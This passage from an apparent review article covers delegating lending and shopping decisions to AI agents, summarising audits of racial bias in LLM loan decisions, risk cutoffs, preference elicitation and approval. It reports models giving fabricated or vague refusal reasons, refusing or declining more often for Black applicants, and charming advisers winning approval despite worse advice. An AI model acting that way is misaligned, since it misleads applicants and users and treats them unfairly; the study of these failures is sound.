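Fairness between applicants is probably the hardest part of the instructions to put into words. The bank may want the agent to treat two people with the same finances alike, or it may want similar approval rates for different groups. These aims conflict if the groups differ in average income or credit score, because a single cutoff then produces different approval rates. The bank also has to decide which facts the agent may use. An applicant's neighbourhood, for example, helps predict house prices but also race.

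Researchers' prompts often leave preferences open too. The lending prompt in *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether agents discriminate, tells the agent to approve or refuse a loan and assign one of five interest rate tiers, from best to highest. It doesn't specify an acceptable default rate or the interest rate for each tier.

### From risk aversion to a cutoff

The formula V = μ − βR from the portfolio experiments can show how much a default attitude to risk might matter here. Suppose a loan earns 12% if the borrower repays and loses 60% if she defaults, while refusing her earns nothing. Then

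μ = 12(1 − p) − 60p = 12 − 72p

R = 144(1 − p) + 3,600p = 144 + 3,456p,

and lending has a positive value if

p < (12 − 144β)/(72 + 3,456β).

A risk-neutral lender (β = 0) accepts a default probability of up to 16.7%. The cutoff falls to about 14.0% with Qwen 3 (8B)'s β of 0.0031, and to about 9.3% with Ministral 3 (8B)'s β of 0.0114. An applicant with a 12% chance of default would therefore get a loan from Qwen but not from Ministral. A lender that refused this applicant a $10,000 loan would give up an average gain of $336.

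This single-loan example is only an illustration, because Buchanan and Foster estimated β from choices between portfolios, and models may be more or less cautious about loans than about portfolios. Even in the portfolio task, a more compact layout cut Ministral's β to 0.0043, which would raise its cutoff to about 13.1% and turn the refusal into an approval.

A bank with many loans, like the dealer who sells fifty cars a year, has less reason to be cautious about each one. For one loan with a 12% chance of default, the standard deviation of the return is about 23 percentage points. For a thousand such loans of equal size, it is about 0.7 points if the defaults are independent. In a recession many borrowers default together, so some caution still makes sense. But an agent that sees one application at a time, with no information about the bank's other loans, could easily be too cautious.

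### The first mortgage audits

The earliest experiments on lending mostly tested for racial discrimination, but they also show how differently models treat risk. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and created 6,000 prompts by pairing each application with three different credit scores and labelling the applicant as Black or white at each score. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had to approve or refuse each application and pick an interest rate between 3% and 10%.

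The model approved 91% of the applications. It approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than white applicants with identical finances, and suggested interest rates for them that were 0.35 percentage points higher on average. The approval gap was equivalent to taking about 120 points off a white applicant's credit score.

The gap was larger for riskier applicants. At a credit score of 654, it was 13.3 points for approval and 47 basis points for the interest rate. On a typical 30-year mortgage of $334,000, that rate difference would cost a Black borrower about $35,700 in extra interest.

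Bowen and colleagues then gave the same task to seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 58% of the applications, and Llama 3 (8B) approved all of them. The instruction was the same each time, so a lender who relied on it would have let whichever model it used decide how much risk to take. All eight models charged Black applicants more. Claude 3 Opus declined to answer more often when the applicant was Black, responding to only 74% of those prompts but nearly all of those about white applicants.

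Real lenders rarely give a model the applicant's race, so the experiment also used names that most people associate with Black or white Americans. With these names, GPT-4 Turbo's racial gap shrank to 1.3 percentage points in approval and 10 basis points in interest rate. The model also approved 70-year-olds 1.6 percentage points less often than 30-year-olds and charged them 17 basis points more. There was no clear difference between men and women.

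Adding the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" removed the racial gap in approvals and cut the gap in interest rates from 35 to 14 basis points. It also lowered rates for white applicants by about 11 basis points on average and slightly reduced the extra interest the model charged for a low credit score, changes that a lender might not want.

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, ran a similar test on five open models from 2024, with 197 simulated applicants. The table shows how many basis points more the models charged Black applicants. In the last column, the prompt named the applicant's university instead of stating a race. The university was either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, which has very few Black students.

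| Model | Race and credit score only | Race and full finances | University and full finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 59 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 13 | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral v0.3 (7B) | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 12 |

Command R charged Black applicants almost a full percentage point less interest when the prompt gave only their credit score, but more when it gave their full finances. An auditor who tested only the shorter prompt would have been wrong about the direction of the bias with the longer one.

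The race assigned to the loan officer also affected what Mistral charged. When the prompt gave only an applicant's credit score and race, Mistral charged Black applicants 37 basis points less than white applicants if it was described as a Black loan officer, and 31 more if it was described as a white one. When the prompt included full finances, it charged Black applicants more in both cases, by 7 and 14 basis points respectively.

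### Newer models and other signals

Results from the 2026 follow-ups differ on whether models still disadvantage Black applicants. For *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Google's Gemma 3 (12B) approved 27.27% of the applicants with typically white names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. Qwen 2.5 (14B) and Llama 3.1 (8B) showed no gap either. Many of the invented applicants had very poor credit scores, so Gemma's low approval rate doesn't mean that it is stricter than GPT-4 Turbo.

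The equal treatment may be fragile. The researchers measured how Gemma's internal activity differed between the two groups of names, then added a large amount of that difference while the model processed applications with white names that it had previously approved. Gemma then refused nearly all of them. So the model does distinguish the groups internally, though its decisions normally don't depend on the distinction.

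In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) found small differences in the opposite direction from the first audits. Eighteen models scored an application for a $10,000 personal loan from 0 to 100. The applicant's finances stayed the same while race, sex, age, citizenship and education varied. The average score was 77. Black applicants scored 0.9 points higher than white ones, women 0.5 higher than men, and people with degrees 1.5 higher than people without. Older applicants scored 0.4 lower. Fourteen of the models favoured Black applicants, but Claude Sonnet 5 did not.

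A gap of one point would change a decision only for an applicant very close to the cutoff, and the prompt didn't set a cutoff. The applicant was also fairly safe, with steady work and no missed payments in five years. Bowen and colleagues found the largest gaps for risky borrowers, so the newer models might show a larger gap on weaker applications.

The largest recent gaps come from an experiment that changed the neighbourhood on mortgage applications. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They presented each one twice to four small open models, once with its actual neighbourhood and once with a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. The prompt gave the minority share of the neighbourhood's population but not the applicant's race.

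Llama 3.1 (8B) refused applications 12 percentage points more often on average when the applicant appeared to live in a minority area. In the worst case, it refused 54.7% of applications from Hispanic areas in New York, compared with 34.0% when the same applicants appeared to live in a white area.

The same model had no gap when names signalled race and charged only 5 basis points more when the prompt stated race alongside full finances. It may have learned in training to ignore a Black-sounding name but not a percentage that looks like ordinary data about a property's location. The neighbourhood prompts also had no credit scores, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood as a result. In Cook and Kazinnik's experiment, more financial detail similarly reduced this model's gap from 59 basis points to 5.

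A lender therefore can't tell from a single test whether its agent treats applicants alike. It would have to test the agent with the same form its applicants fill in.

### When fairness instructions backfire

Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether an added instruction would help. One told the model to ignore the neighbourhood. Another told it to act as a fair-lending examiner and warned that any influence of neighbourhood demographics would be illegal. The table shows how much more often each model refused the minority-area version, in percentage points:

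| Model | No added instruction | Ignore the neighbourhood | Act as an examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance (8B) | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral v0.3 (7B) | 0.6 | near 0 | 1.8 |

A third instruction, to be fair and obey the law on equal credit, increased Qwen's gap to 6.8 points. None of the instructions worked for every model, whereas one sentence had removed GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap. Part of the difference may come from the chat format. The researchers used the same format for all four models instead of the one each was trained on, which could make a model follow the instruction less closely. But a lender can't assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on another.

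The models also had to choose reasons for each refusal from a standard list. Even when a model refused both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the minority-area version. Llama 3.1 cited the collateral more often for that version, although the size of the loan relative to the property's value was the same in both. The finance-trained version of Llama cited credit history more often, although the prompt contained no information about it.

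Mistral almost always made the same decision on both versions of an application, but the reasons it gave differed greatly. It gave "Other" as a reason in 51.3% of refusals in Hispanic areas of New York, compared with 7.7% for the same people in white areas. Fairness instructions generally widened this disparity across the four models. An applicant refused for "Other" doesn't learn what to fix before she applies again, as she would if the refusal cited her debts.

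### A refusal can come from a belief or a preference

None of these experiments shows whether a model is more or less cautious than the lender using it. A model may refuse an applicant because it overestimates her chance of default or because it tolerates less risk than the lender would.

Errors in the estimate can be large. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave a GPT model the details of loans from the online lender LendingClub and asked it to predict repayment as if it were the borrower. It predicted that the lender would write off 1.7% of the loans, but the lender wrote off 12.3%. With an error of that size, even a very cautious agent would approve loans that are far too risky. Under the illustrative cutoffs above, an agent with Ministral's β would lend to someone with a 35% chance of default if it estimated that chance at 5%.

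Bowen and colleagues come closer to separating the two. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to set interest rates for 1,000 loans that real lenders had approved, this time giving it the borrowers' true credit scores but not their race. Its rates correlated with the lenders' rates, and borrowers it assigned higher rates fell behind on payments more often. Much of the link with late payment came from the credit score, since the model's rates no longer clearly predicted late payment once the researchers controlled for the score.

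When the prompt included the borrowers' race, the model charged Black borrowers more than others with the same credit quality. The real lenders hadn't done this, and Black borrowers hadn't fallen behind on payments measurably more often. The researchers conclude that the extra charge probably doesn't help a lender profit. The charge might still reflect a false belief about risk, and a modest difference in repayment might not show up in a sample of 1,000 approved loans.

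Agreement with real lenders is also a poor measure of whether an agent has done what its own lender wanted. Lenders had refused every application in the neighbourhood study, yet the models approved many of them. The lenders could see credit histories that the models lacked, so these approvals don't show that the models were more tolerant of risk. The models' reasons for refusal also matched the lenders' reasons poorly.

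No study appears to have compared a model's loan decisions with the known preferences of a particular lender. Researchers could ask loan managers for the highest default rate they would accept at each interest rate, then give the model applications that state the probability of default. The model would not need to forecast defaults, so any difference between its cutoff and the managers' would mostly come from its preferences.

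### Models that only prepare the file

Much of the current use of language models in lending is in preparing information for the decision. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) lists tasks such as extracting figures from tax forms and bank statements, flagging missing documents and drafting the memo that a credit committee reads. In *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025), ChatGPT rewrites loan officers' written assessments, and a separate model uses the rewritten text to predict default. Cook and Kazinnik describe their experiment as a worst case, because lenders don't normally let a language model decide alone.

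A model that only summarizes loan applications doesn't have to set how much default risk to accept, because a person or a conventional scoring model does that. But it still selects and orders the facts. A summary that opens with a missed payment from four years ago and leaves the borrower's savings for the last line could sway the person who decides.

Using a language model to explain another model's decision carries a similar risk. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) tested GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on LendingClub data. The models reliably restated which factors had mattered most to a credit model when the prompt guided them closely, but their answers often didn't match those factors when they had to work out the explanation themselves. A lender that relied on such unguided explanations could send applicants a fluent but wrong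 reason for a refusal.

Some lenders use AI to recommend a decision and let a person make it. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* describes a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI model used to decide alone, but since the second half of 2023 it has only recommended whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what rate. A loan officer decides after a short interview with the borrower. The recommendation still reflects a tolerance for risk, and an officer who usually accepts it will usually adopt that tolerance too.

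A bank trial registered by Su (2025), in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, could show how much AI advice changes lending. From September 2025 to September 2026, it was to give randomly chosen loan officers an assistant trained on the bank's past loans, and to measure approval rates and the performance of approved loans. Training on past loans would bring the assistant closer to the bank's past decisions, including its mistakes.

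### Borrowers repay less after delegation

A borrower's chance of default may also depend on who made the lending decision. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) tested this with a version of the trust game between a lender and a borrower. Borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated the decision to another person, and less likely still when the lender had delegated it to an algorithm, even though their financial incentives were the same. They explained that lenders who delegated seemed less involved and seemed to have put in less effort.

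Lenders nevertheless preferred delegating to an algorithm over a person. In the loan example above, each extra percentage point of default risk lowers the average return by 0.72 points, so a loan with a 13% chance of default earns 2.6% on average and one with a 15% chance earns 1.2%. An agent that copied the lender's cutoff exactly could therefore approve too many loans, because the lender set that cutoff for borrowers who felt obligated to a person.

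The effect is probably weaker for a mortgage, where a borrower who doesn't pay can lose her home, than in a game that relies on goodwill. It may matter more for small unsecured loans or loans between individuals. If the cause is a perceived lack of involvement, a lender might be able to reduce the effect by having a loan officer call the borrower.

### When every lender uses the same model

One lender's odd preferences usually do limited harm because applicants can go elsewhere, but going elsewhere helps less if other lenders use the same model. Suppose three lenders each refuse 20% of the same 1,000 applicants. If their decisions are independent, about 8 people are refused by all three. If they share one model that always gives the same answer for the same applicant, that number rises to 200. Each lender's refusal rate is 20% either way, so a regulator who checked them one at a time wouldn't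 notice the difference. The real increase would be smaller, since lenders already rely on similar credit scores and tend to refuse the same people.

The applicant with a 12% chance of default shows how a shared attitude to risk could do this. If every lender's agent had Ministral's β, none would lend to her, although a risk-neutral lender would profit from the loan. One less cautious lender would be enough to get her the loan, but lenders may not notice the opportunity, because they rarely learn whether someone they refused would have repaid.

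*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) relates an argument by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that shutting the same people out everywhere is unfair even if the algorithm is accurate overall. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that sharing an algorithm can also lower the average quality of decisions. If one lender misjudges a good borrower, a second lender with an independent method can still approve the loan, but one using the same model will repeat the mistake. If the shared model underestimates risk, the lenders could all make the same bad loans.

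A shared algorithm can also help some applicants. In the theoretical model in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023), it gets more applicants their first choice, because approvals coincide as well as refusals and someone approved everywhere can pick the best offer. However, it also tends to select people whom the decision-makers would like less if they judged them correctly. The model fits jobs or college places better than loans, because a bank that approves one more borrower doesn't have to turn another away. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm raises the risk of exclusion at all.

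The evidence so far is mixed and comes mostly from outside lending. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. For systems built on the same general-purpose model, the result depended on how developers had adapted it. Two banks using the same language model might therefore reach different decisions if each trains it on its own records, but probably not if they only write slightly different prompts.

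In real hiring data, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found 142 pairs of employers that shared at least one screening model. The sharing did little harm because very few people had applied to two employers that used the same model. Borrowers who compare offers from several lenders might be assessed by the same model more often.

Agents can also make the same mistakes because they see the same screen. In *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market*, Li (2026) studied AI borrowers rather than lenders. In each market, 15 agents running on three small models could borrow more, repay or do nothing. Markets ended with 58% more debt when every agent's menu listed borrowing first than when it listed repaying first. In a simulated price crash, lenders in the borrowing-first markets lost about four times as much.

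Using three models added little diversity, because Llama agents made 86% of the purchases on credit and Qwen agents never traded. A regulator who counted the models in use would have overestimated how many independent decisions the market contained.

### What the law decides for the lender

A lender isn't free to choose all of its preferences. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race. As Bowen and colleagues explain, lenders collect data on protected traits so that their decisions can be checked afterwards, but they may not use those data to make the decisions. A bank whose instructions never mention race therefore hasn't left the model free to consider it, because the law already prohibits that.

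In principle, an agent could fill this kind of gap by drawing on law and custom, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed. The early audits suggest that training on the law isn't enough. The models' training data almost certainly included the lending rules, yet the models still charged Black applicants more. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to comply with fair-lending law reduced the gap in approvals by about 70% and the gap in rates by only 30%, less than simply telling it to use no bias.

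Regulation B, which implements the Act, also requires a lender to give specific and principal reasons for a refusal. Citing internal standards isn't enough, and Agarwal and colleagues think that an unexplained "Other" comes close to breaking the rule. A fabricated reason, such as a poor credit history when the model was given no credit history, would be specific but false. Agarwal and colleagues consider it unsettled how the rule applies to model-generated reasons, and who is accountable when a lender relies on another company's model.

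European law puts more weight on human involvement. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) cites Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which regulates decisions based solely on automated processing, and Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. These rules affect how much a lender may delegate, but a human reviewer still needs to know what the lender wants.

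The duties narrow choices about fairness and explanation much more than choices about risk. One bank could refuse everyone with more than a 9% chance of default and another could set the limit at 16%, and both could still treat applicants equally and explain every refusal. The law doesn't set the right cutoff for either bank, so each bank has to give its agent one.

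## Getting a person's preferences to the agent

A bank can give its agent a numerical cutoff, but the owner of the used car has probably never put a number on her attitude to risk. She can write an instruction, show the agent her past choices, or answer its questions.

A person's written instruction can include facts and rules that no earlier choice reveals, such as a loan she has to pay off, but it leaves out anything she doesn't think of or can't put into words. Her past choices can reveal tastes she has never described, but not her reasons. If she sold her last car to the first bidder, the agent can't tell whether she dislikes risk or was moving abroad that week. The agent can ask about what the instruction leaves out, but each question takes up her time, and she may not have an answer.

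### Two agents for each person

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) comp ‌ares written instructions with past choices. Its 267 American subjects each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Two of the pairs were easy, five were hard, and six tested for well-known inconsistencies in how people handle risk. Subjects then wrote a prompt describing their preferences and could still consult their earlier choices. Finally, they chose for themselves in 13 new pairs of the same kinds.

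For each subject, two agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the new choices, one using only the 13 earlier choices and the other using only the prompt. Subjects had a reason to write a useful prompt because their bonuses could depend on what these agents picked for them. They didn't know their own new choices would serve as the benchmark, so they had no reason to make those choices match their prompts.

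| Basis for the prediction | Correct predictions (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude with no information about the subject | 65 |
| Claude with two easy choices | 68 |
| Claude with the subject's own prompt | 71 |
| Claude with a prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73 |
| Claude with all 13 choices | 74 |
| Standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75 |

The agent with the choices did better on all three kinds of question, but the overall difference of three points is less than half a question in 13. The difference looks bigger when measured from the 65% that Claude scored knowing nothing about the subject, since the prompt added about six points to that and the choices about nine. Two choices were enough to match the average prompt if they came from the hard pairs or the pairs that tested for inconsistencies. Easy pairs reveal less, probably because nearly everyone answers them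 the same way.

Prompts written by Claude closed the gap. Claude received a subject's 13 choices and the same directions as the subject, then wrote a description from which a second agent predicted 73% of the new choices, not statistically different from 74%. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. Claude used the words "expected" and "value" seven times as often as people did, while people used "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude.

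Ellis and Huang conclude that their subjects had trouble putting their preferences into words. The task involved no bargaining, so a weak bargaining strategy can't explain a weak prompt. That makes the experiment a cleaner test of machine fluency than the car sales in *Agentic Interactions*.

Lack of effort may explain part of the gap, though. Subjects had to spend only a minute on the prompt, and one decision from one of four sets determined the main bonus. Raising a prompt's accuracy by three points would have changed that bonus in fewer than one case in fifty. Claude's prompts still require past choices, because somebody has to make the choices before Claude can describe them. Their advantage is that a person can read and correct them.

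When the researchers repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, GPT's own prompts did no better than people's, at 71%, but GPT reached 74% with Claude's prompts. So Claude's prompts seem to work because of their content, not because a model reads its own style more easily.

### Whose prompts worked

The choices gave better predictions for 46% of subjects and the prompt for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Prompts came closer to matching the choices among people who were more patient, more comfortable with AI, and more consistent about risk.

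Consistency here means, for example, that a person who prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40 should also prefer a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $40. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four. If u is her utility function and getting nothing is worth zero, she should prefer the $30 option in the first pair if u(30) > 0.8u(40), and in the second if 0.25u(30) > 0.2u(40). These conditions are equivalent, yet many people choose the sure $30 in the first pair and the 20% chance of $40 in the second.

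The experiment gave each subject four chances to make a reversal of this general kind. For people who made none, the fitted accuracy was 77% with prompts and 78% with choices. For people who made all four, it was 61% and 68%. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who reverse have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. But somebody who answered at random would make two of the four reversals on average, so some of the subjects who reversed may have been choosing carelessly.

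People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Each subject had to pick one of the two agents to make decisions for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not clearly better than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but those expectations were often wrong.

The two kinds of information can conflict when an agent has both. The two Claude agents disagreed on a quarter of the predictions, and in those cases a Claude agent with both the prompt and the choices followed the prompt 67% of the time. When the two GPT-5.4 agents disagreed, a GPT-5.4 agent with both followed the prompt 49% of the time. A principal who supplies both without saying which takes priority therefore leaves that choice to the model's default.

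### When past choices mislead

Suppose a person picks the option she really prefers with probability q. An agent that knows her preferences perfectly will match her next choice with probability q. An agent that simply repeats what she did last time in the same situation will match it with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

If q is 80%, the first agent is right 80% of the time and the second 68%. The 74% in the lottery experiment may therefore be closer to the best possible result than it looks. No participant answered exactly the same question twice, so the experiment doesn't show how close.

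People's choices about money can vary a lot when they face the same decision again. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had 1,052 Americans play five economic games for real stakes and repeat them two weeks later. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's second choices differed from their first by 0.21 on average, while predicting the sample average for everyone would have missed by 0.28. A person's own earlier choice in the same game was therefore only a moderately better predictor than the average person's choice.

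Random mistakes matter less as the record grows, because an agent can look for a rule that fits most of the choices, but consistent mistakes don't average out. Somebody who always takes the sure $30 and then the 20% chance of $40 may value certainty for its own sake, or she may misjudge how much a small probability is worth. The agent sees the same choices either way. If she values certainty, the agent should copy her. If she is misjudging the odds, copying her costs her money, even though a match rate counts it as a success.

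Delegation can also remove the reason for a past choice. Suppose the car owner has always accepted the first decent offer because she hates haggling. An agent that copies her will accept early too, even though she no longer has to haggle and might be glad of the extra money. One sentence from her explaining why she accepted early would prevent this, because the record of her choices doesn't include her reason.

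People's descriptions of themselves can also be inaccurate. *One Size Fits None*, a 2026 paper on AI investment advice, notes that investors overstate their tolerance for risk when markets are rising and understate it after losses. It also finds that the models' recommended portfolios depend mostly on this self-reported tolerance and too little on age, income, time horizon and access to cash. These factors determine how much risk a person can afford, which may be less than she says she wants. The car owner, for example, might honestly describe herself as adventurous but still have a $19,000 loan to repay.

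### Five minutes with an adviser

An agent that asks questions can find out about the loan. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested how well a small model, Llama 3.1 (8B), interviews investors. Each participant read a short story about an imaginary investor and answered the model's questions as that person. The story implied three preferences, such as wanting regular dividends, so the researchers knew what the model should have learned.

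The median interview took 5 minutes and 11 seconds. The model identified 70% of the preferences, compared with 85% for a human expert and 50% for guessing. It nearly matched the expert for a growth investor and a cautious investor, but got only 53% right for an investor who looked for undervalued companies and accepted risk. Some participants confused terms such as "growth stock" and "value stock", and the model sometimes made up a preference when the answers were vague or contradictory.

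Participants then discussed four stocks with the adviser and ranked them. A financial expert had already ranked the stocks for each imaginary investor. Without any information from the interview, the participants' rankings had a correlation of 0.11 with the expert's. With that information, the correlation was 0.31 overall, 0.48 when the interview had captured more than half of the preferences, and −0.23 when it hadn't.

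The negative figure suggests that a failed interview can be worse than no interview, but the researchers didn't assign failure at random. A participant who misunderstood the story would have given the model wrong answers and might have ranked the stocks badly regardless of the model's advice. The model is old and small. Newer ones would probably interview better, but they would still have to deal with people who mix up their terms.

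A longer conversation doesn't help much if it covers the wrong subjects. In a study by Park and colleagues, an AI interviewed each participant for about two hours about their life and views before the economic games. Claude Opus 5.5 then tried to answer as that person. With the interview and a set of survey answers, it matched 73% of the person's responses to a social survey, up from 60% when it knew only their demographics. Its predictions in the economic games didn't improve. Their average error was 0.29, compared with 0.27 from demographics alone.

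*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) similarly distinguishes the traits that interviews bring out from the policies people use to make decisions. The two-hour interview followed a general script about people's lives and wasn't designed to predict how they divide money, so a short interview about the decision at hand, like those Anthropic held for Project Deal, could still work better.

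Some designs combine questions with choices. In *PreFER* (2026), an automated investment adviser proposes a portfolio, updates its estimate of the client's risk aversion from her feedback, and repeats this until she is satisfied, so she never has to describe her attitude to risk in the abstract. The method in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) turns a short question-and-answer session into a numbered list of rules, which the agent applies to later decisions.

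### What a question costs

The value of asking a question depends on how likely the answer is to change the decision and how much a wrong decision would cost. Suppose the agent selling the car would hold out by default but sees a one in three chance that the owner would rather take the sure money, in which case holding out costs her the equivalent of $300. Asking her is then worth about $100 on average, which easily justifies a short message, as long as she can reply before the buyer leaves. Asking about a $5 difference in the price of a toaster would not be worth the interruption.

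Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measured this trade-off with eight models in shopping and customer-service tasks. Simulated users started with a vague request and revealed details only when asked. The researchers calculated the cost to the user's attention as

A = Σ(1 + e + w),

where the sum runs over the agent's questions. For each question, e runs from 0 to 1 and measures how hard it is to read and answer, and w, on the same scale, measures how avoidable it was. A question is avoidable if, for example, the user has already answered it or the agent could have looked up the answer. Two human annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, and three quarters of their clear judgments rated the one with the higher A as more tiring.

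With no limit, the agents asked 2.84 questions per task and earned 49.4 points out of 100. The results imply that they would have earned about 35 without asking anything, so the questions added about 14. The table shows what happened when the researchers capped the number of questions:

| Most questions allowed | Cut in attention cost (%) | Points lost | Share of the gain from asking that remained (%) |
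|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 7.1 | 49 |
| 2 | 52 | 4.0 | 71 |
| 3 | 36 | 2.8 | 80 |

The first question an agent asks helps the most, and questions after the third add little. But agents differ a good deal in how well they ask. In telephone and internet support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

In the shopping tasks, the bigger problem was the questions the agents didn't ask. Each simulated shopper held back about seven requirements, such as a package size or a price limit, and the agents learned only 31% of them even with no cap. Real shoppers might volunteer more than these simulated ones. In a smaller test with the benchmarks' original user instructions, which didn't make users hold back this way, caps still saved users' attention.

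Even when an agent knows what the shopper likes, it may also need to ask. In *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a second model checks whether the product information settles the shopper's main concern. If it doesn't, the agent has to ask for confirmation instead of buying. For example, if a shopper worries about noise and a dishwasher's product page doesn't mention it, the agent has to ask before ordering, even if the shopper would love everything else about the dishwasher.

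### Preferences that don't exist until someone asks

All of this assumes that the person has a preference to convey. Psychologists have long argued that people often construct their preferences when they face a choice, rather than recalling ones they already had. If so, an agent that asks the car owner how much risk she accepts is partly creating her answer.

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) tested a mild version of this idea with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material, participants could state a preference or ask for help first. All 25 needed help with at least one feature, but which features varied from person to person. Participants went on to state a preference in 85% of the cases where they asked for examples and 75% of the cases where they asked for a technical explanation.

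A plain question is therefore not always enough. Someone who has never heard of lyocell can't say whether she prefers it to viscose. But the researchers counted any written answer as a preference. The participants may have held these views firmly, or they may have written something only because they were asked. Asking them again a week later would help distinguish the two.

Saracay and colleagues tested five models on simulated shoppers who knew only some of what mattered to them. Given a full list of preferences, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94% of the time. When it had to talk to the shopper instead, for up to five turns, the shopper ended up with the right item only 28% of the time. None of the models usually explained technical features, and one in five of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said. Fuller descriptions of the example items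 raised GPT-4.1 mini's success rate from 36% to 46%.

Each of these simulated shoppers had a target item, taken from a real person's purchases or ratings, that fixed all her preferences in advance, and the conversation only made her aware of them. The simulations therefore don't test the strongest form of the objection, which is that a real shopper may have no preference until the conversation produces one. In that case, there is no best action a* to compare the agent's choice with, and the formula for the loss from delegation doesn't apply.

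The objection applies to only some of what a principal needs to convey. The owner's loan and a tenant's rent limit exist whether or not anyone asks about them. The objection is most convincing for tastes and for trade-offs that a person has never had to make. The agent's choices on those need to be judged by some other standard, and an obvious candidate is whether the person approves of them afterwards.

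### Is approval enough?

An agent can easily win a person's approval. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as renting an apartment or buying a smart lock. An AI assistant first asked half the people two questions about their tastes and followed their answers. It gave the other half a recommendation straight away. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a stated requirement. For example, one recommended lock would take two weeks to arrive when the instructions called for installation within a week.

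People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reading the recommendation, 55 seconds instead of 81, and accepted more of them unchanged:

| Recommendation | Accepted without questions (%) | Accepted after questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Met every requirement | 61 | 76 |
| Broke a requirement | 39 | 52 |

Some of this extra approval was deserved, because without questions the assistant had to guess people's tastes and its recommendations suited them less well. But matching someone's tastes doesn't make up for missing a deadline. People also accepted faulty recommendations more often when the fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about (60% of the time) than when it concerned another topic (43%).

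Most participants who accepted a faulty paragraph hadn't noticed the fault. They left the paragraph unchanged 92% of the time when they later said they had noticed no problem, but only 24% of the time when they said they had noticed the fault. So if approval is the standard, it should come from someone who knows what is wrong with the choice.

Approval can also depend on an agent's manner. Takayanagi and colleagues compared an outgoing adviser with a more reserved and careful one. Participants were more willing to use the outgoing adviser, although their stock rankings agreed less with the expert's after talking to it. If people rate an agent by how they feel afterwards, charm could improve its ratings more than better advice would.

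Someone would have to ask the car owner whether she approves of the agent's choice before she knows the result, because a lucky result could lead her to approve the wrong choice. They would also have to show her the sure $19,500 next to the gamble and its odds. The agent that made the choice shouldn't describe the two options, since it could easily make its own decision look better.

Even then, her answer may depend on the order of the options or the wording of the question. If her answer stays the same regardless, the agent can reasonably treat it as her preference, whether she already had it or just formed it. If her answer keeps changing, she may be close to indifferent, and either option would suit her about equally well. But she may also be confused about the odds, and with a loan to repay, a mistake could be expensive.

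## Changing the defaults and limiting the delegation

A principal who knows what she wants can state it in an instruction. She or the company that supplies her agent can also change the model so that its default preferences are closer to hers. Or she can leave the model as it is and delegate less of the decision.

### Training a model to take a chosen amount of risk

Buchanan and Foster changed the risk attitude of Llama 3.1 (8B) by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further on a narrow set of examples. They used the same formula as in their measurements, V = μ − βR, and picked a target β* for the risk aversion they wanted. For each pair of portfolios, the formula then gives the gap that the logits of the two letters should have:

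target gap = κ[(μ_A − μ_B) − β*(R_A − R_B)].

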